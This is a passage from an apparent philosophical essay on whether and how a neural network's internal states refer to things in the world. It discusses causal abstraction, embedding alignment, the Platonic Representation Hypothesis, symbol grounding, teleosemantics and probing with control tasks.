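Lewis also had an answer that does not rely on causes. In papers from 1983 and 1984, he argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities among things. Being north of something is fairly natural, but the reinterpreted relation, which differs only where Paris and Lyon are involved, is not. Lewis proposed that the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making sense of what people say and do with assigning natural referents. This rules out cup-distance, because it is defined only by Newman's list.

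If Lewis is right, the argument from arbitrary relations fails. However, the naturalness of a relation is a fact about the world, not the network, so an interpreter who appeals to it is relying on more than the weights and activations. Naturalness also cannot distinguish between equally natural candidates. For example, two trios of towns at distances 3, 4 and 5 stand in the same relation of distance, as do the two ways of pairing b and c in the symmetrical case.

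Networks that do arithmetic are a realistic example. In addition modulo 12, multiplying every number by 5 preserves all the sums. The sum 9 + 5 = 2 becomes 9 + 1 = 10, which is also correct. Multiplying by 7 or 11 works too, so, counting the original, there are four ways to assign numbers to the states of such a network, and the relation is ordinary modular addition in all four. An interpreter can tell them apart by checking which state the numeral "5" produces, but this relies on how people use the numeral.

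### Any network, any algorithm

Interpretability researchers have encountered a version of Newman's problem. Causal abstraction is a popular way to decide whether a network implements a particular algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

In one task with four inputs, the right answer is "true" if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. One algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. To test whether a network follows this algorithm, a researcher runs it on an input where both pairs match and on another where the first pair does not. She copies from the second run into the first only the activations that supposedly record whether x₁ = x₂. If the algorithm describes the network, the output should change from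 "true" to "false". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts.

The relevant activations may not belong to a few separate neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h). They swap some of these coordinates, apply the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network. They train φ to maximize the accuracy. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations of the activation space.

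The definition of causal abstraction does not include this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
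4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since every input produces distinct activations, φ can work as an enormous look-up table. It identifies the input from the activations, finds the value the algorithm's variable would have, and puts it in one coordinate. The spare coordinates record everything else. After a swap, the inverse map has to produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm prescribes, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map computes the algorithm, while the network provides little more than a distinct label for each input and some way of reaching each output. Newman could give his teacups any structure because he was free to define the relation,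 and the freedom to define the coordinates has a similar effect here.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the task with four inputs, accuracy with linear maps dropped sharply at the third layer of a small network, which suggested that the network held the two comparisons in its early layers. With more powerful non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. These maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

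The results for language models were more striking. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models fail the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice the problem also occurs in models the theorem does not cover. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete.

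Limiting the maps to simple ones blocks the result because a rotation cannot store a look-up table. A rotation of n activations has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, which is 120 for the 16-neuron layers of the small network. It can change the directions along which one reads the activations, but it cannot compute whether x₁ = x₂ if the network hasn't done so. If swaps along a rotated direction have the predicted effect on many new inputs, the network is therefore much more likely to have computed the quantity itself. The protection is incomplete, since linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Li and colleagues required simple functions in their definition of a world model for a similar reason.

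The limit is harder to justify. Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information along directions or in flat subspaces. If this were always true, the limit would exclude no encoding that networks actually use. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for the language task because linear maps scored higher as the model's ability improved, but they admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument.

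The way networks compute offers a partial justification. Each layer starts by multiplying its input by a table of weights, so it can immediately use a quantity that lies along a direction. If extracting the quantity takes an eight-layer map, the remaining layers may be unable to use it. Testing on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised its examples.

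These reasons favor some accounts of a network's computation over others, but they do not help to choose the domain the computation is about. Suppose the simplest possible map shows that the small network does compute whether x₁ = x₂. The map would be the same whether the inputs were measurements of towns or of teacups.

### Matching without labels

A structuralist can reply that cup-distances and look-up tables are contrived, and that the interesting question is whether simple relations match without anyone having designed them to. The best evidence that they do comes from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text or picture into a single vector and places items with similar meanings close together. Two models trained separately will usually give the same sentence quite different vectors, but the relations among one model's vectors may be similar to those among the other's.

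Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between the vectors of different text models without using any text that both models had processed. They gave each model a different million passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. They trained a translator to meet several conditions at once. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, a vector translated there and back should return to where it started, and similarities between pairs of vectors should survive translation. When they removed individual conditions, the translator almost never found the right text.

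They tested the translator by translating the vector of a new text and checking whether the nearest genuine vector in the other model's space belonged to the same text. The table gives the range across pairs of models built on different underlying networks.

| Test | Candidate texts | Right text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the training collection's source | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
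| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages, with one model (CLIP) that was also trained on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts, so the top row is far above chance. The table leaves out pairs of models built on the same underlying network, because their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. The method needs a lot of data. In one experiment, it matched 81% of texts correctly when the passages for one of the models were cut to 50,000, but only 1% when they were cut to 10,000.

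Text models have all learned from human writing, so a match between words and pictures would be more impressive. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) looked for one in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. For each of ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and a language model's vectors for several phrases. They computed the distances among the ten picture vectors and among the ten word vectors, then searched for the pairing that made the two sets of distances agree best. This is the problem of the three towns with ten points instead of three, which gives 3,628,800 possible pairings.

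A random pairing gets 10% of the categories right on average. The best results were 80% on one set of photographs and 100% on another, both with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions. In a stricter test, an algorithm sorted the photographs into ten clusters without using the categories, and the researchers then matched the clusters to words. This classified 51.1% of the photographs correctly.

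With more categories, the method worked only for favourable selections, which Schnaus and colleagues found by using the true pairing to identify categories on which the two models already agreed. The obstacles they name include symmetry, which may let several pairings fit equally well, and abstract ideas such as freedom of speech, which have no counterpart in photographs. They also report that agreement between the two sets of similarities falls steadily as they scramble the true pairing, even for networks with random weights. Some of the shared structure may therefore come from the pictures and texts themselves and not from anything the models learned.

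### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation for such matches. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and texts are shadows of the same world, and models trained on either come to resemble each other because they come to resemble that world.

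Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the ten nearest in a language model, then measured the overlap, with a score of 1 meaning identical neighbours. The scores were low but were higher for more capable language models. Four papers published in 2026 re-examined this result and reached conflicting conclusions about what it means.

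Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher by chance. On some measures, vectors with more dimensions look more alike even when they are unrelated, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours models with more layers. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions to find the scores expected without any relationship. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances or the overall layout, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

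You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because only the global measures depended on exact distances. They devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links joining all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with the models' ability. Both local and global agreement weakened as they required distances to match more closely.

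Two models' nearest neighbours may overlap only because there are few candidates. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 test items but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, while the overlap between models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest item to a picture of a car may be another car in both models, but in a large one, the vision model's nearest item may be a car in the same pose and the language model's a caption about the same make. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable, so the two kinds of model share broad categories. They also found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning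 tests no longer came with a closer match to vision models.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute that last finding to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a broad knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. But the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had an overlap a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

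We don't yet know whether the trend will continue, or whether it is local or global. The results on distances and large collections matter more for reference, because whether a match is unique depends on fine detail. In the example with distances 3, 4 and 5, if we accept any pairing that gets each distance right to within one unit, three of the six pairings pass instead of one. Agreement between models on broad categories could support the claim that a state stands for a city and not a frog, but it would be much harder to show from this that the state stands for Paris and not Lyon.

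Better training might close the gap. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for a class of models that learn to give similar vectors to paired inputs while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out. If each pair consists of two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions, encoders trained separately on pictures and on texts learn the same representation up to a rotation. The theorem assumes a finite world, observations that each determine the state of the world, unlimited data, perfect optimisation, the same pattern of pairs in both media and a solution unique apart from rotations.

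They tested the idea with a text encoder of 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. Its overlap with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia test was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. Without using any picture-text pairs to align the two spaces, they got the right category among the top five guesses for 64% of images in a 100-category test. The best published figure with ordinary language models was 56%.

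The theorem assumes that both encoders observe the same world. It shows that a common world leads to matching structure, but the structuralist needs the converse, that matching structure implies a common world. The proof suggests that the converse is false. The only facts about the world it uses are the probabilities π(z, z′) that a training pair consists of observations of states z and z′. If the states of another world had the same probabilities, training there would be the same mathematical problem and have the same solution up to a rotation, even though the symbols stood for different things. An encoder trained on photographs of Twin Earth would align with our texts just as well as one trained on photographs of Earth.

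The training pairs also contain information from outside the text, because someone or something has to establish that two captions describe the same scene. In the largest experiments, the texts for each image were its original caption and two descriptions that an image-captioning model generated from the image.

### Matching one representation to another

All these experiments match vectors to other vectors. Such a match can give one set of vectors a referent only if the other set already has one. Two atlases of an invented country could agree in every detail without either referring to a real place.

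For example, in their privacy experiments, Jha and colleagues imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. They translated the vectors into the space of a model that the attacker could query freely, and recovered some information about as many as 80% of a sample of emails from the energy company Enron. Geometry made the translation possible, but the attacker could read the result only because researchers already knew which texts produce which vectors in the second model, and people who read English know what the texts are about.

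Similarly, when Schnaus and colleagues matched the vector for the word "dog" to a cluster of photographs, the cluster was connected to dogs because dogs had stood in front of cameras. The match gave a state of a language model a real connection to animals in the world, which a structuralist can fairly count as progress. However, the connection came from the cameras, and the match only extended it to the word.

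A few such connections can settle many others. In the example with distances 2, 2 and 1, learning that b stands for town B also settles what c stands for. Balestriero and LeCun show that, under the assumptions of their theorem, k suitable pairs are enough to find the rotation between two k-dimensional representations, and that rotation then matches every other item. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a simulation of how children learn words in which known pairs similarly help to match new ones. The learner knew a small set of words with their pictures and had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known words and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

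Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained systems share much of their structure but reject the conclusion that this structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. The similarity might come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. Each of these would give the models similar structure without making that structure unique to what the models represent.

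Structure can still be good evidence of what a representation refers to. In the test with ten categories, an interpreter given the ten words and the ten groups of photographs could pair them correctly using distances alone. To do the same for a network's states, she would need a list of the things they might stand for. A structuralist who wants to explain reference, and not just detect it, could require that the network use the correspondence to produce its outputs. This would rule out a match that has no effect on what the network does, but it would not distinguish the twin networks, which use their patterns in the same way.

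## How training could tie a text-trained model's states to things

If structure alone does not tie a network's states to Paris, training might. But the basic language model is trained only on text, and two well-known thought experiments suggest that text is not enough to create that tie.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything in their own right, and not only because people interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to other strings, so she never reaches anything outside the book. Harnad thought that AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to their shapes, were in the same position.

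Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering one castaway in the other's place. The castaway uses the signal for "coconut" to mean coconuts, but the octopus has no way to connect the two. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus has learned only the form of the messages, not their meaning, and they thought the same of a model trained only on text.

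Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the substitution. This separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the octopus gives good answers, and whether its signals are about coconuts.

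They call Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem when it applies to networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They distinguish referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, from four other things people call grounding. These are connections to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to a body of knowledge, and to what speakers have established in conversation. A representation could have some of these connections without any link to a coconut. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

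### Selection for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their answer on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation in terms of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is how earlier hearts helped animals survive. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges for a similar reason. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, the firing is an error because the neuron has failed to perform its function.

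In its final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection, through evolution or learning, must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The second condition offers a solution to Fodor's disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren present teleosemantics as an influential response to it. If the Paris direction survived training because it carried information about Paris, then its function is to indicate Paris, and the sentence about Lyon's silk workshops activates it by mistake.

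Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-trained models meet the first condition fairly easily. People encounter things and write about them, so their writing carries information about those things. The connection is indirect, but so are many of our own, since most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) sees a significant hurdle here, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This seems less of a problem for lasting facts, such as Paris being in France, because they leave a steady trace in what people write.

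Showing that training selects states for carrying information about the world is harder, because next-token prediction rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore relies on the later stage of training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model's weights to make answers like it more probable. Suppose these people always prefer the more accurate answer. They will prefer an answer that puts Paris in France to one that puts it in Spain, and they will be right because Paris is in France. Internal states that help produce true answers survive because of the information they carry, and so acquire the function of carrying it.

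Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a model refers, since the procedure is not what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a model refers is a separate matter from how impressive it is. Many simple organisms have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system might produce impressive results without any such states.

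A more serious difficulty is that judges can only reward what they believe to be true. If they all shared a misconception, training would reward it. Training might therefore select states for carrying information about the judges' opinions rather than about the facts. Fodor's point about causal chains applies here too, because the judges are an extra link between the fact and the reward. A defender can reply that the judges' opinions were mostly correct because they had checked the facts, so the facts help explain why the states survived. This is plausible for the location of Paris but less so for subjects on which the judges were guessing.

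Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in some domains. In a board game, the legal moves depend on where the pieces are. A model that predicts the next move from a list of earlier ones will do better if it keeps track of the board, so training may select a state because it carries information about the position. Researchers have found such states in models trained on game records and shown that these states affect the output. The argument is strongest for games because the position and the rules limit the next move much more strictly than facts about Paris limit the next word of a travel guide.

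### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things without a camera or a body, because a text-trained model can meet both of their conditions for reference. They also argue that having a camera or a body is not enough for reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a model with visual input is CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give each picture a vector similar to its caption's. The pictures came from cameras pointed at real things, so CLIP's states carry information about those things. But training rewarded it only for matching pictures with their captions. If all the captions had called dogs "cats", training would have rewarded CLIP for matching pictures of dogs to "cats". They therefore doubt that CLIP's states have the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching task requires.

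SayCan combines a language model with a robot. When someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the language model breaks the job into steps, such as finding a sponge, and the robot carries them out. SayCan's developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's actions did not affect the model's internal states or change what they refer to.

In a 2026 post about the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer systems for which this is no longer true. Models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and records of a robot's movements, and training preserves some of their states because those states help the robot achieve a result. A body can thus contribute to reference if the success or failure of its actions shapes the weights.

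The post also raises the possibility that models have states whose content matches no human concept, because their training rewards very different things than human learning does. A state might track something that helps predict text but that nobody has a word for. If an interpreter were trying to decide whether such a state stood for Paris or Lyon, both answers would be wrong.

### If Poland moved its capital

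Williams asks whether structural correspondences could establish reference instead. He agrees that they are too common to do so by themselves, and requires that the system exploit the correspondence. This means its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match relations among things in the world.

Two examples show why the philosopher Nicholas Shea needs both requirements. He imagined that neurons differ slightly in colour and that the differences happen to mirror relations among things in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the match has no effect. In the second example, relations among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain could well be sensitive to the relations among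 its own activity patterns, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches its prey.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the sensitivity requirement. In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the network added a particular vector to its activations, and without this step it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the network was processing China pushed the answer towards "Beijing". Often the intervention only raised the right city's rank among possible answers, and in 37% of cases it did nothing. Williams tentatively suggests that the network uses the offset between a country's vector and its capital's.

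Establishing whether success depends on the match is harder, because one must first decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. The model still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". With the same weights, activations and output, it has failed if its task is to state the capital but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

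Williams follows Shea in using history to determine the task. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. Frogs snap at any small dark thing that flies past, but they kept this habit because such things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to predict text has the task of predicting text, since its training rewarded probable continuations even when they were false. After the move to Kraków, "Warsaw" is still a success for that model, but it is a failure for a model that developers have also tuned on human judgements of honesty and helpfulness, because the tuning penalised false answers.

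We can't tell what a model's states represent just from knowing its task. A model trained to predict text might use facts about the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's real capital and then replace it with a wrong one. Or it might rely entirely on which country names and city names tend to occur together.

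Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using cases where common word pairs differ from the facts. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust the activations to match the real country-capital pairs more closely, then separately adjust them to match the common word pairs, and see which change improves performance more. Better performance means more probable text for a model that only predicts text, and more true answers for one tuned for accuracy.

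In a similar experiment in 2023, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations for city names to match the cities' real latitudes and longitudes either more or less closely. Weakening the match made two models much worse at naming the country a city was in, while strengthening it helped slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict text. The researchers also did not test how well the activations matched word statistics, so the experiment does not show which correspondence the models use.

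### Chains of use

Some philosophers think the words a model produces could refer even if none of its states were selected for carrying information. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a sentence that says Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. If Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's beliefs therefore cannot be what makes his word refer to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, it refers to Peano because Luke has joined a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because the ants belong to no such community.

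On this view, a model's input is more than mere form, contrary to the octopus argument. The words in the training text have histories that connect them to things, even if the model has no access to those histories. Whether the model can refer depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, although they think the way chatbots converse counts in favour. They compare a model to Izzy, a man isolated since birth with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The comparison is suggestive, but Izzy is human and can presumably form intentions, which some philosophers deny that models can do.

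This difference may matter because, as *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues, the same expression can have many interpretations, and a speaker's intentions must determine which is correct. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if reference requires an intention, it must be an undemanding one, since young children use names successfully without being able to explain what a name is. They do not claim that models have even an undemanding intention. They also mention Lederman and Mahowald's proposal that a model's words could refer even if the model is not a member of the community of speakers, because it draws on human text in a way that is sensitive to whether the text is intelligible.

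Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also trace content to causal history, but they think existing theories of this kind are modelled too closely on human speakers and need adapting for AI. In their main example, an imaginary bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit scored her 550. Lucie asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network's neurons and connections, but the diagram doesn't answer her question. The bank then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to assess political affiliation.

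A chain of use is easier to establish than a history of selection, but an interpreter learns less from it. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about the words in a model's output. If it is correct, the word "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to the city. That would not establish that a particular direction in the model's activations also refers to the city, and an interpreter would still have to show what that direction contributes to the model's use of the word.

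### Identical copies and Swampman

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions and adds one of his own. He distinguishes reference from inferential meaning, which consists of relations between pieces of text, such as "buys a car" implying "buys a vehicle".

| Position | Do models have inferential meaning? | What gives them reference? |
|---|---|---|
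| 1 | No | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | Nothing |
| 3 | Yes | Internal structure that matches other representations |
| 4 | Yes | Chains of use |
| 5 | Yes | Human feedback, so only chatbots refer |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Internal structure and outside causes |

Søgaard assigns Bender and Koller to position 1, and both Cappelen and Dever, and Mandelkern and Linzen, to position 4. He assigns Coelho Mollo and Millière to position 5, which is not quite right, since they think predicting text may sometimes be enough. Søgaard himself thinks different words get their referents in different ways, with internal structure the more natural explanation for colour words and chains of use the more natural one for names.

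Søgaard's case for internal structure depends on a distinction between weak and strong reference. Weak reference is to a representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors or recordings of brain activity, while strong reference is to the world itself. Experiments that match vectors without labels are evidence of weak reference. Søgaard remarks that people generally have no direct access to things either, only to representations of them. Perry and his co-authors rejected this theory of the mind, but the notion of weak reference can be useful without accepting that theory. But an interpreter who says that a direction stands for Paris is making a claim about strong reference.

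Søgaard's main objection to position 5 concerns identical copies. Suppose a model trained to predict text already performs so well that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. The model before fine-tuning, A, is then identical to the model after it, B. If only fine-tuned models refer, B refers and A does not. People could upload and copy both models until there were many identical files, and Søgaard finds it absurd that only some of them could refer to anything.

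A selection theorist could object that fine-tuning may not have selected anything if it left every weight unchanged, in which case A and B have the same functions and the same referents. But this objection does not apply when two different training histories happen to produce the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model that has only learned to predict text but, by an extraordinary coincidence, has the same weights as a fine-tuned one. They accept that some states refer in the fine-tuned model but not in its duplicate.

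Two physically identical things can differ because of their histories. A perfect forgery of a banknote can match a genuine one in every physical detail, but it isn't legal money because of where it came from. Similarly, if the twin networks refer to different cities, then networks with the same weights can differ in what they refer to. The selection theorist makes the stronger claim that a state can refer to something in one network and to nothing in its duplicate.

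In the extreme case, which the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman behaves just like the original, but he has no history, so on standard selection theories none of his states represents anything. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject those theories. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an equivalent for language models, in which the random starting values of an untrained network happen to equal the weights of a trained one. They accept that the untrained network's states would refer to nothing, because no process has made some of its answers successes and others failures. This is hard to believe, because the network would answer questions about Paris as well as the trained one. According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds that Swampman's states would have no settled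 content at first but could acquire it as he learned from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would start to give the network's states content too.

Søgaard also objects that chains of use are too easy to acquire. A model that processed a whole library but learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same causal connection to the library's authors as a much better model. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their external histories are the same, but only the first has learned something sensible. This is a good reason to think that understanding depends on a model's internal organisation, but a weaker objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue only about reference and already hold that Luke can refer to Peano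 while knowing almost nothing about him.

### Weights without their history

On most of these accounts, someone who has only a model's weights lacks the facts that determine what its states refer to. To apply a selection theory, she needs to know what the training rewarded and which states survived because of it. To apply the chains-of-use theory, she needs to know where the text came from and whether the model counts as a member of the community that wrote it. She could test Williams's sensitivity requirement by experimenting on the network, but she could not tell which of its answers were successes. Position 3 relies most on what is inside the network, but she would still need a second set of representations to compare with the first.

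The weights do provide evidence about how they were trained. A network with random weights would practically never be able to converse in English, so if she found one that could, she could be almost certain that somebody had trained it on English text. If it answered questions politely and declined dangerous requests, she could also infer that somebody had fine-tuned it. It would be much harder to tell whether the judges had rewarded true answers or just answers that sounded convincing.

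With the coincidentally identical models, she could not tell at all. If Poland moved its capital, both models would still answer "Warsaw" by the same computation, but by Williams's criterion only one would be making a mistake.

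## What probes and interventions show

An interpreter who doesn't know how a model was trained can still run experiments on it. Two kinds of experiment support most claims that a network represents something. The first trains a probe, a small model that predicts a labelled fact from the network's activations. The second is an intervention, which changes an activation and records what happens to the output.

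### How a probe works

Suppose she wants to know whether some layer of a language model distinguishes passages about Paris from other passages. She runs several thousand passages through the network and saves the activations z at that layer for each one. She then labels each passage 1 if it is about Paris and 0 if it isn't. The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

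The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for passages labelled 1 and low for the rest, without changing the network's weights. Finally, she tests the probe on passages she held back. If it gets 95% of them right when half are about Paris, the label is decodable from that layer, and w is a candidate for the Paris direction.

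A researcher supplies the labels used to train a probe. To train one for passages about Paris, she chooses that topic and labels the passages by reading them. She could instead label them by whether they mention the Seine and train a probe for that, and the two probes would agree on most passages. A probe can therefore show where in a network she can decode a fact she has already named, but it can't identify a referent she hasn't thought of.

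It is also unclear what a probe's score means. According to Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have taken a good score to show that a representation is of high quality, or that the information in it is readable or extractable, and a poor score to show that the information is missing. But a poor score may only mean that the probe was too simple.

### Control tasks

A probe may score highly because of its own ability to learn. If every input produces different activations, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling, for much the same reason that Sutter and colleagues could map any algorithm onto any network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this ability.

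Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of a language model called ELMo to sort words into 45 categories, such as noun and verb. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these categories, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word from the activations and memorising its category. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

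| Probe | Real categories (%) | Random categories (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the 1,000-unit probe does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned about grammar. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the meaningless labels, can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

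Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random categories, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn the random categories equally well from any activations. But those categories depend on which word is present, and the activations carry information about that.

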